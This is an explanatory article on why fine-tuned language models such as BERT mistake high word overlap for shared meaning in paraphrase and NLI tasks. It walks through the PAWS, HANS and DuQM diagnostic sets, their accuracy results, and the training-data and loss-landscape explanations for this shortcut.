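# Why pre-trained language models mistake similar wording for the same meaning in sentence pairs

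## What does it mean to mistake similar wording for the same meaning?

A language model that compares two sentences can treat them as equivalent because they share the same words. The standard example is a pair of travel queries, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, used this pair to illustrate a failure of the best paraphrase classifiers of the time, including some built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. These classifiers tended to label two sentences as paraphrases whenever their words matched closely. For example, a BERT classifier trained on questions from the website Quora labeled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases. However, the same classifier correctly recognized that a question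 about the cheapest flight from South America to Europe differs in meaning from one about the reverse trip.

Many larger systems compare sentences as part of their work. *Comateformer* (Li, Liang and Zhang, 2024) lists uses such as ranking candidate answers to a question, aligning translated texts and cleaning data for large language models. A system that relies on shared words to make these comparisons will work most of the time but fail on pairs that any reader finds easy.

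### The two tasks

Sentence-pair classification means choosing one label from a short fixed list to describe how the meanings of two sentences relate. Most research on the overlap error concerns two tasks of this form.

Paraphrase identification labels a pair of sentences as paraphrases or not. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases, but they would not be if one of them reversed the direction of travel. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, define a paraphrase as a sentence that has the same meaning as another but is not identical to it. According to an earlier survey, "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" is not strictly a paraphrase of "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", because only the second sentence states that the company finished the bridge. Liu and Soh apply their definition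 less strictly and accept the pair, since most people would interpret both sentences the same way.

Natural language inference, or NLI, has three labels and a direction. The question is whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis.

- *Entailment*: if the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" is true, the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" must be true as well.
- *Contradiction*: "This is not a contradiction" rules out "This is a contradiction".
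- *Neutral*: "The actor paid the judge" leaves open whether "The judge is rich".

The two tasks are closely related because two paraphrases entail each other. Entailment in one direction is not enough. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one, so they are not paraphrases.

Sentence pairs with exchanged roles are hard to fit into the three NLI labels of entailment, neutral and contradiction. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) discusses the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The pair could be neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge, or a contradiction, because anyone who hears the premise will assume that the help went one way. McCoy and colleagues therefore merged these two labels into non-entailment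 for their own test examples, since entailment is wrong either way.

### Measuring overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words that two sentences have in common, whatever their order. Two formulas make this exact.

The Jaccard index uses the set of distinct words in each sentence. If A and B are the two sets,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

that is, the number of words found in both sentences divided by the number found in at least one. Liu and Soh use one minus this quantity, under the name lexical deviation, after reducing each word to its dictionary form so that "met" and "meet" count as one word.

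The other formula, which Zhang and colleagues use, starts from word counts. Take every word that occurs in either sentence, and write down how often each sentence contains it. This gives two lists of numbers, u and v, and their cosine is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² · √Σ vᵢ²).

Both measures run from 0, for no shared words, to 1. Only the cosine takes repeated words into account, and neither measure depends on word order.

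The two flight queries have the same six words, each occurring once. Their Jaccard index is 6/6 = 1, and their cosine is 6/(√6 · √6) = 1.

The questions "What should I learn to be a hardware engineer?" and "What should I learn to be a software engineer?" differ in one word. Each has nine words, and they share eight, so the pair has ten distinct words. Their Jaccard index is 8/10 = 0.80, and their cosine similarity is 8/9 = 0.89.

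A paraphrase can score far lower. "Planes leaving NYC for Florida" describes the same journeys as "flights from New York to Florida", but the two phrases share only the word "Florida". The first has five words and the second has six, so their Jaccard index is 1/10 = 0.10 and their cosine similarity is 1/(√5 · √6) ≈ 0.18.

The table sets these pairs beside two examples from Zhang and colleagues in which a similar change of wording leaves the meaning intact.

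| Sentence pair | Change | Same meaning? | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flights from New York to Florida / flights from Florida to New York | places exchanged | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The team also toured in Australia in 1953. / the same sentence with "in 1953" moved to the start | phrase moved | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What should I learn to be a hardware engineer? / What should I learn to be a software engineer? | one word replaced | no | 0.80 | 0.89 |
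| Erikson formed the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians. / Erikson founded the rock band Spooner with two fellow musicians. | one word replaced | yes | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| flights from New York to Florida / planes leaving NYC for Florida | nearly all words replaced | yes | 0.10 | 0.18 |

No threshold on either measure classifies all these pairs correctly. A threshold low enough to accept the pair about planes leaving NYC would also accept the pair with the reversed flights, and pairs with perfect overlap can have either the same meaning or different meanings.

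In NLI, the relevant overlap is one-sided. McCoy and colleagues describe a rule by which a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, even if the premise contains extra words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" both contain every word of "The actor paid the judge", and both have a Jaccard index of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.88 with it, but only the first entails it.

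### Role swaps and minimal edits

The misleading pairs in the table come about in two ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the other.

A role swap keeps all the words but exchanges who does what to whom, or which place is the origin and which the destination. The flight queries are an example, and so are "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The sentences in each pair differ only in word order and the grammatical structure that goes with it, so a model that receives only word counts gets the same input for both and cannot learn to tell them apart.

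A few swaps like this barely change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues asked five people whether "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music" means the same as the question with the centuries reversed. Three said no and two said yes. The split is understandable, because if one thing is different from another, the second is also different from the first.

A minimal edit changes a sentence's meaning by replacing, inserting or deleting a word or two, such as changing "hardware" to "software" or deleting "not". The two sentences no longer contain exactly the same words, but the model must still judge how much the difference matters, because replacing "formed" with "founded" also changes one word and can leave the meaning the same. That judgment requires knowledge of word meanings, whereas recognizing a role swap requires sensitivity to sentence structure.

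BERT classifiers have also failed on pairs with minimal edits. Li and colleagues report that BERT gave the hardware and software questions a similarity of 99.26% and labelled them paraphrases. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DABERT*, report the same error for "How can I tell if this girl loves me?" and the version about a boy, and for two questions that differed only in asking about 12-digit or 42-digit numbers. Both groups chose their examples to show the benefit of a modified architecture, so the examples do not show how common the error is. They also do not establish its cause. "Hardware" and "software" appear in similar contexts, so a model might confuse the questions because it represents those two words alike, rather than because the questions share eight other words.

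### How the models process a pair

These models are trained in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, a model learns to predict parts of a very large amount of ordinary text. BERT, for example, learned to fill in words that had been hidden and to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. Neither task requires anyone to label sentences for meaning.

Researchers then fine-tune the model by adding a small output layer for the labels of one task and continuing training on labelled examples. The Quora collection has about 364,000 training pairs for paraphrase identification, and MNLI, a widely used NLI collection, has about 393,000. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe pre-training followed by fine-tuning as the prevalent approach for language-understanding models with fewer than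 a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The model represents text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector with information from other tokens. The model gathers this information through self-attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens in the input. This produces a contextual vector, which depends on the surrounding text. For example, "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Similarly, "Florida" can get a different vector after "from" than after "to", so this type of model can in principle register a role swap.

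The information a model can use to compare two sentences depends on how they enter it. A cross-encoder takes both sentences as a single input, so the tokens of each can attend to the tokens of the other. BERT fine-tuned in the usual way on sentence pairs is a cross-encoder. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025) examines one that scores documents against search queries. Its attention weights suggest that the early to middle layers match query terms with document terms, and that from the middle layers on, the model matches tokens whose vectors already carry contextual meaning.

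A bi-encoder turns each sentence separately into one vector, the sentence embedding, and then compares the two embeddings, usually by their cosine. The formula is the one given above for word counts, but the numbers in an embedding come from training and do not correspond to individual words. The model computes each embedding without access to the other sentence, so the comparison can reflect the difference between a flight to Florida and a flight out of Florida only if the embeddings already encode it.

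The reason to accept this restriction is speed. To compare 10,000 sentences with one another, a cross-encoder has to process nearly 50 million pairs, while a bi-encoder processes each sentence once and then compares the vectors with simple arithmetic. It is less clear how much accuracy is lost. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) states that Sentence-BERT, the best-known early bi-encoder built on BERT, matches BERT's accuracy on tests of semantic similarity. But in *Dual Path Modeling for Semantic Matching by Perceiving Subtle Conflicts*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs on ten datasets and found that the smaller version of BERT averaged 85.8 as a cross-encoder and 80.4 as a bi-encoder. On the Quora questions, the scores were 89.1 and 82.6. They attribute the gap to the cross-encoder's ability to align phrases across the two sentences. However, their averages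 do not separate misleading pairs from the rest.

### Shortcuts and test scores

A classifier with 89% accuracy on Quora questions may have learned a shortcut instead of learning to recognise paraphrases. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on most training examples but is not the rule the model was meant to learn. One example is judging that two sentences have the same meaning because they use the same words.

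*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the general problem using a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. Counting white pixels would have worked on the training pictures too, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and nothing in those pictures marked shape as the intended criterion.

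The usual test could not have exposed this. Researchers commonly split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity that makes a shortcut work in training also appears in the test set. Du and colleagues describe the same weakness in language tasks that involve two texts, where a model can rely on the overlap between the texts instead of their meaning. If 5 test pairs in every 1,000 are role swaps, a classifier that gets every one of them wrong can still score 99.5%. Shortcuts also occur without fine-tuning. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence of them in large language models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

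To find out which rule a model follows, we need examples on which the candidate rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues made such examples by moving the stars to where moons had appeared in training. For sentence pairs, researchers use a diagnostic set, which is a test set built so that a model using a particular shortcut must fail on part of it. Zhang and colleagues built PAWS for paraphrase identification, and McCoy and colleagues built HANS for NLI.

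## How was the error measured, and how large was it in fine-tuned models?

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups built diagnostic sets of sentence pairs and tested fine-tuned classifiers on them. PAWS and HANS, both from 2019, mostly rearrange words. Minimal edits are covered by an English NLI set from 2018, made just before BERT appeared, and by DuQM, a 2021 set of Chinese search questions.

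### Building PAWS

Testing for the overlap error requires many sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, some of them paraphrases and some not. Zhang and colleagues made such pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences, using both software and human raters.

The first method swaps words. A program labels each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. The sequence of labels then serves as a template. For "flights from New York to Florida", the template has two slots for places, and either place can go in either slot. The program fills the slots from left to right, using every word of the original exactly once. At each step it keeps the 100 partial sentences that a language model rates most probable.

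From the finished sentences, the program takes the most probable one that differs from the original. If s is the original and s′ the new sentence, the program accepts the pair when

LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0,

where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns. With natural logarithms, this means that the new sentence can be up to about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of candidates got through. Zhang and colleagues also removed nearly all pairs in which the swap merely reversed a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

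Annotators then read each generated sentence without seeing its source, and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 12% of the 16,280 Quora sentences. Five raters judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair had the same meaning, and the final set includes only pairs on which at least four agreed. The task was easy for people, and individual judgments on the Quora pairs matched the majority 92% of the time even before this filter.

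Swapping words usually changes the meaning. The raters found that 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases, so a model could have done well by always answering "no". To get more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues used back translation. They translated each sentence into German, kept the five best translations, then translated each of those back into English and again kept the five best, which gave up to 25 versions of a sentence. From these they selected versions whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with those of the original, and favored those with a changed word order. Raters accepted 94.9% of the resulting 26,897 pairs as paraphrases.

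The last step balances the labels by pairing the swapped version of a sentence with its back translation. If both mean the same as the original, they form a new paraphrase pair. If only one does, they differ in meaning and form a new non-paraphrase pair. If neither does, they may or may not mean the same as each other, so the program leaves the pair out. The Wikipedia part of PAWS, built this way, has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases.

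The translation systems handled Quora questions poorly, so the Quora part, PAWS-QQP, uses only word swapping. It has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

### Scores on PAWS

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the ordinary Quora collection, without any PAWS pairs, and tested them on ordinary Quora questions and on 677 pairs from PAWS-QQP.

| Model | How it compares the sentences | Quora accuracy (%) | PAWS-QQP accuracy (%) |
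|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | one vector per sentence, from single words and adjacent word pairs | 83.2 | 29.0 |
| BiLSTM | one vector per sentence, from reading it in both directions | 86.3 | 34.8 |
| ESIM | reads each sentence in order, then classifies the pair | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | aligns words across the sentences, ignoring their order | 87.8 | 33.3 |
| DIIN | compares short phrases across the sentences | 89.2 | 32.8 |
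| BERT | processes both sentences as one input | 90.5 | 33.5 |

All six models scored between 83% and 91% on ordinary questions and below 40% on PAWS-QQP. The failure affected bi-encoders (the first two models in the table) as well as a cross-encoder (BERT). PAWS-QQP has only 677 pairs, so each score on it has a margin of error of three to four percentage points, and the small differences between BERT, DIIN, Decomposable Attention and the BiLSTM mean little.

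Random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scores 33.5% must be repeating the same mistake. It seems to label too many pairs as paraphrases. Under a third of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would score about 30%.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, confirmed this by scoring paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately. Averaged over five training runs, BERT classified 96.9% of the PAWS paraphrases correctly but only 9.8% of the non-paraphrases, labelling the rest as paraphrases. On ordinary Quora questions, the same classifiers correctly rejected 92.5% of the non-paraphrases.

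BERT hardly distinguished paraphrases from non-paraphrases on PAWS-QQP, so moving the cutoff would not have fixed its errors. The classifiers output a probability and label a pair a paraphrase if it is above 0.5. A badly placed cutoff could cause the same errors if real paraphrases got higher probabilities than other pairs but both were above 0.5. To measure ranking without a cutoff, Zhang and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. It is high when a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, and a random ranking scores about the same as the share of paraphrases, which is roughly 30% in PAWS-QQP. BERT scored 96.3% on ordinary questions and 35.1% on PAWS-QQP.

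The result was also stable across repeated training runs. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), BERT averaged 90.9% on Quora and 34.5% on the same 677 PAWS pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on PAWS.

### Three nested rules in HANS

HANS tests whether an NLI model follows any of three simple rules, all of which lead to the answer "entailment".

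- *Lexical overlap*: the rule described earlier, by which a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words.
- *Subsequence*: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This rule fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. This rule fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

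The rules are nested because every clause in a sentence is also an unbroken stretch of its words, and every such stretch uses only words from the sentence. McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of test items separate by making sure that the items for a broader rule did not also fit a narrower one.

Each rule had ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", producing pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template generated 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in total, half of them entailments.

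McCoy and colleagues used two controls to make the items fairer. First, they chose words so that either version of a swapped sentence would be plausible. If a premise described a student reading a book and the hypothesis described a book reading a student, a model could reject the hypothesis as absurd without comparing the sentences. Second, they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in each construction the test required, so that the items would not depend on grammar missing from that data. For example, recognizing that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" requires knowing that a clause can follow "believed".

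BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequences and 98% for constituents when the rule gave the right answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. Three older models did worse on most of these items, scoring between 1% and 11%.

BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap items varied by sentence type. It was 0% on swaps of subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", and 39% on conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists".

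These numbers come from a single training run, and some of them depend heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but their scores on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. The table compares these 100 runs with the original run on the lexical overlap items where the correct answer is non-entailment.

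| Type of sentence | Original run (%) | Mean of 100 runs (%) | Range of 100 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 0–66 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 0–4 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 33 | 9–67 |
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 41 | 4–76 |
| Conjunction | 39 | 45 | 12–72 |

The original 0% on swaps was therefore at the bottom of the range, and a typical run got about one in five right. Runs failed much more consistently on passives. Across the 100 runs, classifiers also averaged only 5% accuracy when the subsequence rule was wrong and 13% when the constituent rule was wrong.

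The overall HANS score hides most of this error because half the items are entailments, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report an average of 62.9% for BERT, which is 12.9 points above that baseline.

People also find HANS harder than ordinary NLI. Three linguists who did not know the project scored 97%, but 95 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, compared with 92% for workers from the same site on MNLI in an earlier study. Some of the sentences are known to mislead human readers, so 100% is not the right standard for every item. However, the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), while BERT's errors were almost all on non-entailments.

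### Changing one word

The first of these diagnostic sets tested word replacement instead of word order. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the training data of SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, and changed one word in each to make a hypothesis. Replacing a word with a synonym or a broader term was meant to give an entailment, and replacing it with an opposite or another member of the same category was meant to give a contradiction. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar", because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same scene.

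Every replacement word occurred in the SNLI training data, so none was new to the models. Glockner and colleagues dropped hypotheses that contained rare word combinations, and three crowd workers checked each remaining pair. The final set had 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1% on this set, compared with 87.7% on the SNLI test set, so the new pairs were easier for people.

Models trained on SNLI were less accurate on the new test set than on the ordinary one. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 65.6% for ESIM, from 84.7% to 51.9% for Decomposable Attention, and from 86.0% to 62.2% for a model that encoded each sentence separately. The new set contains 7,164 contradictions, enough that a model that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 87%.

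ESIM's accuracy varied widely by type of word, which may seem like more evidence of an overlap shortcut. It got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but only 25.4% of the pairs that swapped one country for another and 3.3% of those that swapped planets. Glockner and colleagues suspected that the models did well on synonyms because the sentences shared so many words, not because the models recognized the synonyms.

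But ESIM got 96.1% of the contradictions made by changing a color right, even though these sentence pairs overlapped just as much. Its accuracy depended on whether it had learned that the two swapped words exclude each other. It was 40.2% when the pair of words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% when the pair had appeared this way at least 100 times.

Supplying the missing knowledge closed most of the gap. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) describes KIM, an extension of ESIM that uses WordNet, a database of synonyms, opposites and other relations between words. KIM scored 83.5% on the new set, 18 points above ESIM, although the two were less than one point apart on SNLI. Pre-training on large amounts of text appears to have helped even more. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*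 (2019), the smaller BERT model scored 92.2% and the larger one 94.2%, about the same as the estimated human score.

The low scores in 2018 therefore mostly reflected a lack of knowledge about words. When the models lacked that knowledge, they may still have used overlap as a shortcut to choose an answer, since they could otherwise have guessed "contradiction" or "neutral" as often as "entailment".

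### Real search questions in DuQM

HANS and PAWS cover few minimal edits, and the set by Glockner and colleagues covers only replacements. In *DuQM*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of edits in Chinese. They took questions from the log of a commercial search engine and changed them by replacing a word, inserting a word or swapping two words. They kept a changed question only if it also appeared in the log, which means a real user had typed it. Three language experts labeled each of the 10,121 pairs, which cover 32 kinds of change.

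Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned six models, all versions of BERT or its successors, on LCQMC, a collection of Chinese questions similar in form to search queries, so unfamiliar material cannot easily explain a drop in accuracy on DuQM. All six scored between 87% and 88% on the LCQMC test, but on DuQM they scored from 66.6% for BERT to 73.8% for the two largest models. The DuQM totals are hard to interpret because 72% of its pairs are non-paraphrases, and a model that labeled every pair a non-paraphrase would have matched or beaten most of the six.

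The results for each kind of change are more useful. The table gives some of them for BERT and the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that was pre-trained more extensively. The examples are translations.

| Change | Example | Same meaning? | BERT (%) | Large RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap where order is irrelevant | can I eat fish with egg / egg with fish | yes | 97.3 | 93.3 |
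| Swap where order matters | Beijing to Shanghai flights / Shanghai to Beijing flights | no | 14.5 | 52.0 |
| Noun replaced | U.S. green card application / visa application | no | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Adjective replaced by its opposite | what fruit is low in fat / high in fat | no | 50.6 | 91.7 |
| Noun inserted | how to fry eggs / egg noodles | no | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Adverb inserted | why burp / why always burp | no | 3.7 | 5.8 |

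BERT accepted nearly all swaps as having the same meaning, whether or not they did. Large RoBERTa did much better on swaps that changed the meaning, although it scored only 0.6 points higher than BERT on the LCQMC test. A smaller RoBERTa scored 26.8% on these meaning-changing swaps, so model size probably explains part of the improvement.

Among minimal edits, BERT detected most noun replacements but missed most noun insertions. One possible explanation is that insertions leave more word overlap. If a question has n different words, inserting a new word gives a Jaccard index of n/(n + 1), while replacing a word gives (n − 1)/(n + 1). For a nine-word question, these are 0.90 and 0.80. After an insertion, the longer question also contains every word of the shorter one.

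But overlap cannot explain all the differences. Replacing an adverb lowers overlap as much as replacing a noun, yet BERT scored only 19.1% on replaced adverbs, so the kind of word matters too. Some of the adverb labels are also debatable, since many people would accept the same answer to "why burp" and "why always burp". Zhu and colleagues used the majority label and did not calculate how often their experts agreed, so the 3.7% may partly reflect a stricter standard of sameness than the one in the training data.

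### What a low score can prove

One objection to diagnostic sets is that their sentences are artificial. Few people would write a HANS sentence such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", and a model might fail on it simply because it is odd.

Zhu and colleagues found that artificial examples can greatly exaggerate a model's weakness. They used two programs, PWWS and TextFooler, that replace words with synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. RoBERTa-large scored 58.1% and 57.1% on the examples the programs produced. It scored 81.5% and 87.8% on examples that human reviewers checked for naturalness and labeled. The unchecked examples could contain bad grammar or replacements that changed the meaning, so these flaws probably caused some of the apparent errors.

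The results on role swaps are less open to this objection because every question in DuQM came from a real user. BERT got only 14.5% of the meaning-changing swaps right. It makes similar errors on ordinary test data. In the study of 100 BERT runs, McCoy and colleagues found 526 MNLI pairs that every run got wrong. Some of these pairs had doubtful labels, but one was a clear role swap. Its premise described a man who left one horse behind and borrowed another, and its hypothesis switched the horses.

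A low score can also reflect a gap in the training data rather than a limit of the model. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed distinguishing the two by training the model on a few examples from the diagnostic set and testing it again. If it then does well on both the diagnostic set and the original test, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the cause is more likely a limit of the model.

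They tried this on an NLI set that adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which reduces overlap without changing the meaning. After 100 examples, ESIM had recovered more than 90% of its lost accuracy and still did well on the original test. BERT also improved on PAWS-QQP, reaching 85% when Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to its training data. Its original 33.5% therefore reflects what it had learned from Quora questions, not an inability to learn the difference.

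A model can also learn to pass a diagnostic set without gaining the skill the set was meant to test. ESIM learned to solve a set of arithmetic problems after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary NLI fell. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of that set. For example, 95% of the hypotheses containing "more than" or "less than" had the label "neutral".

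Comparing items where a shortcut works with items where it fails helps to show whether a model is using the shortcut or lacks knowledge. If BERT did not understand passives, it should have made mistakes on both kinds of passive item in HANS. In the original run, it scored 100% on items where the answer is entailment, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It scored 0% on items where the answer is non-entailment, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". BERT answered entailment on both kinds, as the overlap rule predicts.

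This comparison alone cannot show that shared words trigger the answer. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, unusual sentence would get the same scores. DuQM is a better check because all its pairs come from the same search log but differ in how closely their words match. BERT rejected 86.6% of the pairs with a replaced noun but only 14.5% of the pairs with the same words in a different order. A general tendency to answer "paraphrase" to search questions would have lowered both scores.

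## Why does fine-tuning teach the shortcut?

BERT could learn to handle most of PAWS, so its failures probably come from its ordinary training data. If judging by shared words gives the right label for nearly all the training examples, the few remaining errors do little to move the model toward a better rule.

### How rare the exceptions are

McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in the MNLI training set whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Of these pairs, 2,158 were labeled entailment, as the overlap rule predicts, and 261 had another label. They did the same for the two narrower rules that HANS tests.

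| Rule | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Accuracy where the rule applies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5 |

The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts. Subtracting the subsequence counts leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs, in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words or skips some in the middle. This group includes role swaps, yet even here the overlap rule is right 82% of the time.

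The Quora questions show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 1,000 of the 400,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves about 200 pairs, or 0.05% of the collection, that have the same words but are not paraphrases. Most non-paraphrases in Quora are questions on related topics, which seldom share all their words.

A model gains almost nothing by learning these exceptions. Getting all 261 exceptions right instead of wrong would raise accuracy on MNLI's 393,000 training pairs by

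261 / 393,000 ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

If exceptions are equally rare in the MNLI development set, six or seven of its 9,815 pairs are exceptions. By comparison, the 100 BERT runs described earlier differed in accuracy by up to 1.2 points on that set, or more than 100 pairs.

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors, but the result is much the same. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model knows only that a pair has full overlap, and treat neutral and contradiction as one label. Its best policy is to give entailment a probability of 0.892, which produces an average loss on these pairs of

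−(0.892 ln 0.892 + 0.108 ln 0.108) ≈ 0.34.

These pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so they add about 0.002 to the average loss over all of MNLI. Learning to handle every exception would therefore reduce the loss by no more than that. For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among the three labels has a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The evidence against the overlap rule is even weaker than the 261 exceptions suggest. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could handle these cases by learning a second shortcut, which is to predict "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That would leave 128 exceptions, or about one training pair in 3,000.

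They suspect that other NLI datasets have the same gap. MNLI draws on several genres, so the scarcity of exceptions probably does not come from one type of writing. They conjecture that it comes from crowdsourcing, which was used to produce the MNLI pairs.

The training data only partly explain the shortcut, because models trained on the same pairs failed to different degrees. SPINN, an older model whose input includes each sentence's grammatical structure, did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the subsequence and constituent items in HANS. MNLI must therefore contain some evidence against these two rules, which a model with the right built-in assumptions can use. BERT's errors, however, are unlikely to come from a lack of grammatical information. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that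 requires distinguishing subjects from objects.

### The data fit more than one rule

A model that relies on word overlap and a model that works out who did what to whom would give the same label to almost every MNLI training pair. The training data therefore do little to favor one approach over the other, and chance differences between training runs can decide which one a model learns.

The 100 BERT runs show this directly because they differed only in chance details of training. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, and all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. But McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% across runs on the HANS items where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

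This spread is too large to come from the chance selection of test items in HANS. The test set has 1,000 items that swap subject and object. At the average accuracy of 19%, random variation in a sample of that size would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but the standard deviation across runs was 17 points.

Differences between runs on ordinary test sets often mean much less. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT model on MRPC, a paraphrase identification dataset. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited supply of similar pairs was only 0.21 points. Most of the apparent differences in quality therefore came from the particular pairs in the test set. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation set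 beat the average on the test set by just 0.09 points, so choosing a run by its validation score achieves little. The larger BERT model was less stable, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that results on HANS vary between runs because the loss has many local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters that no small change can improve. If many such settings fit the training data equally well, the starting weights and the order of examples can determine which one a run reaches.

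Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea using the same 100 classifiers. They treated the parameters of each model as a point in space and moved in a straight line from one model to another. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of two trained models, each point on the line is a new model with parameters

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

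If the loss stays low along the whole line between the two models, they lie in the same basin, or low region, of the loss surface. If the loss rises partway along the line, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst classifiers on the lexical overlap items in HANS. The models within each group were well connected to one another, but barriers separated the two groups. The researchers then sorted all 100 models into two clusters according to the barriers between them. They measured these barriers on ordinary MNLI pairs, so the sorting did not use HANS scores.

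| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 88 | 12 |
| Mean MNLI accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| Mean accuracy on HANS items where lexical overlap misleads (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |

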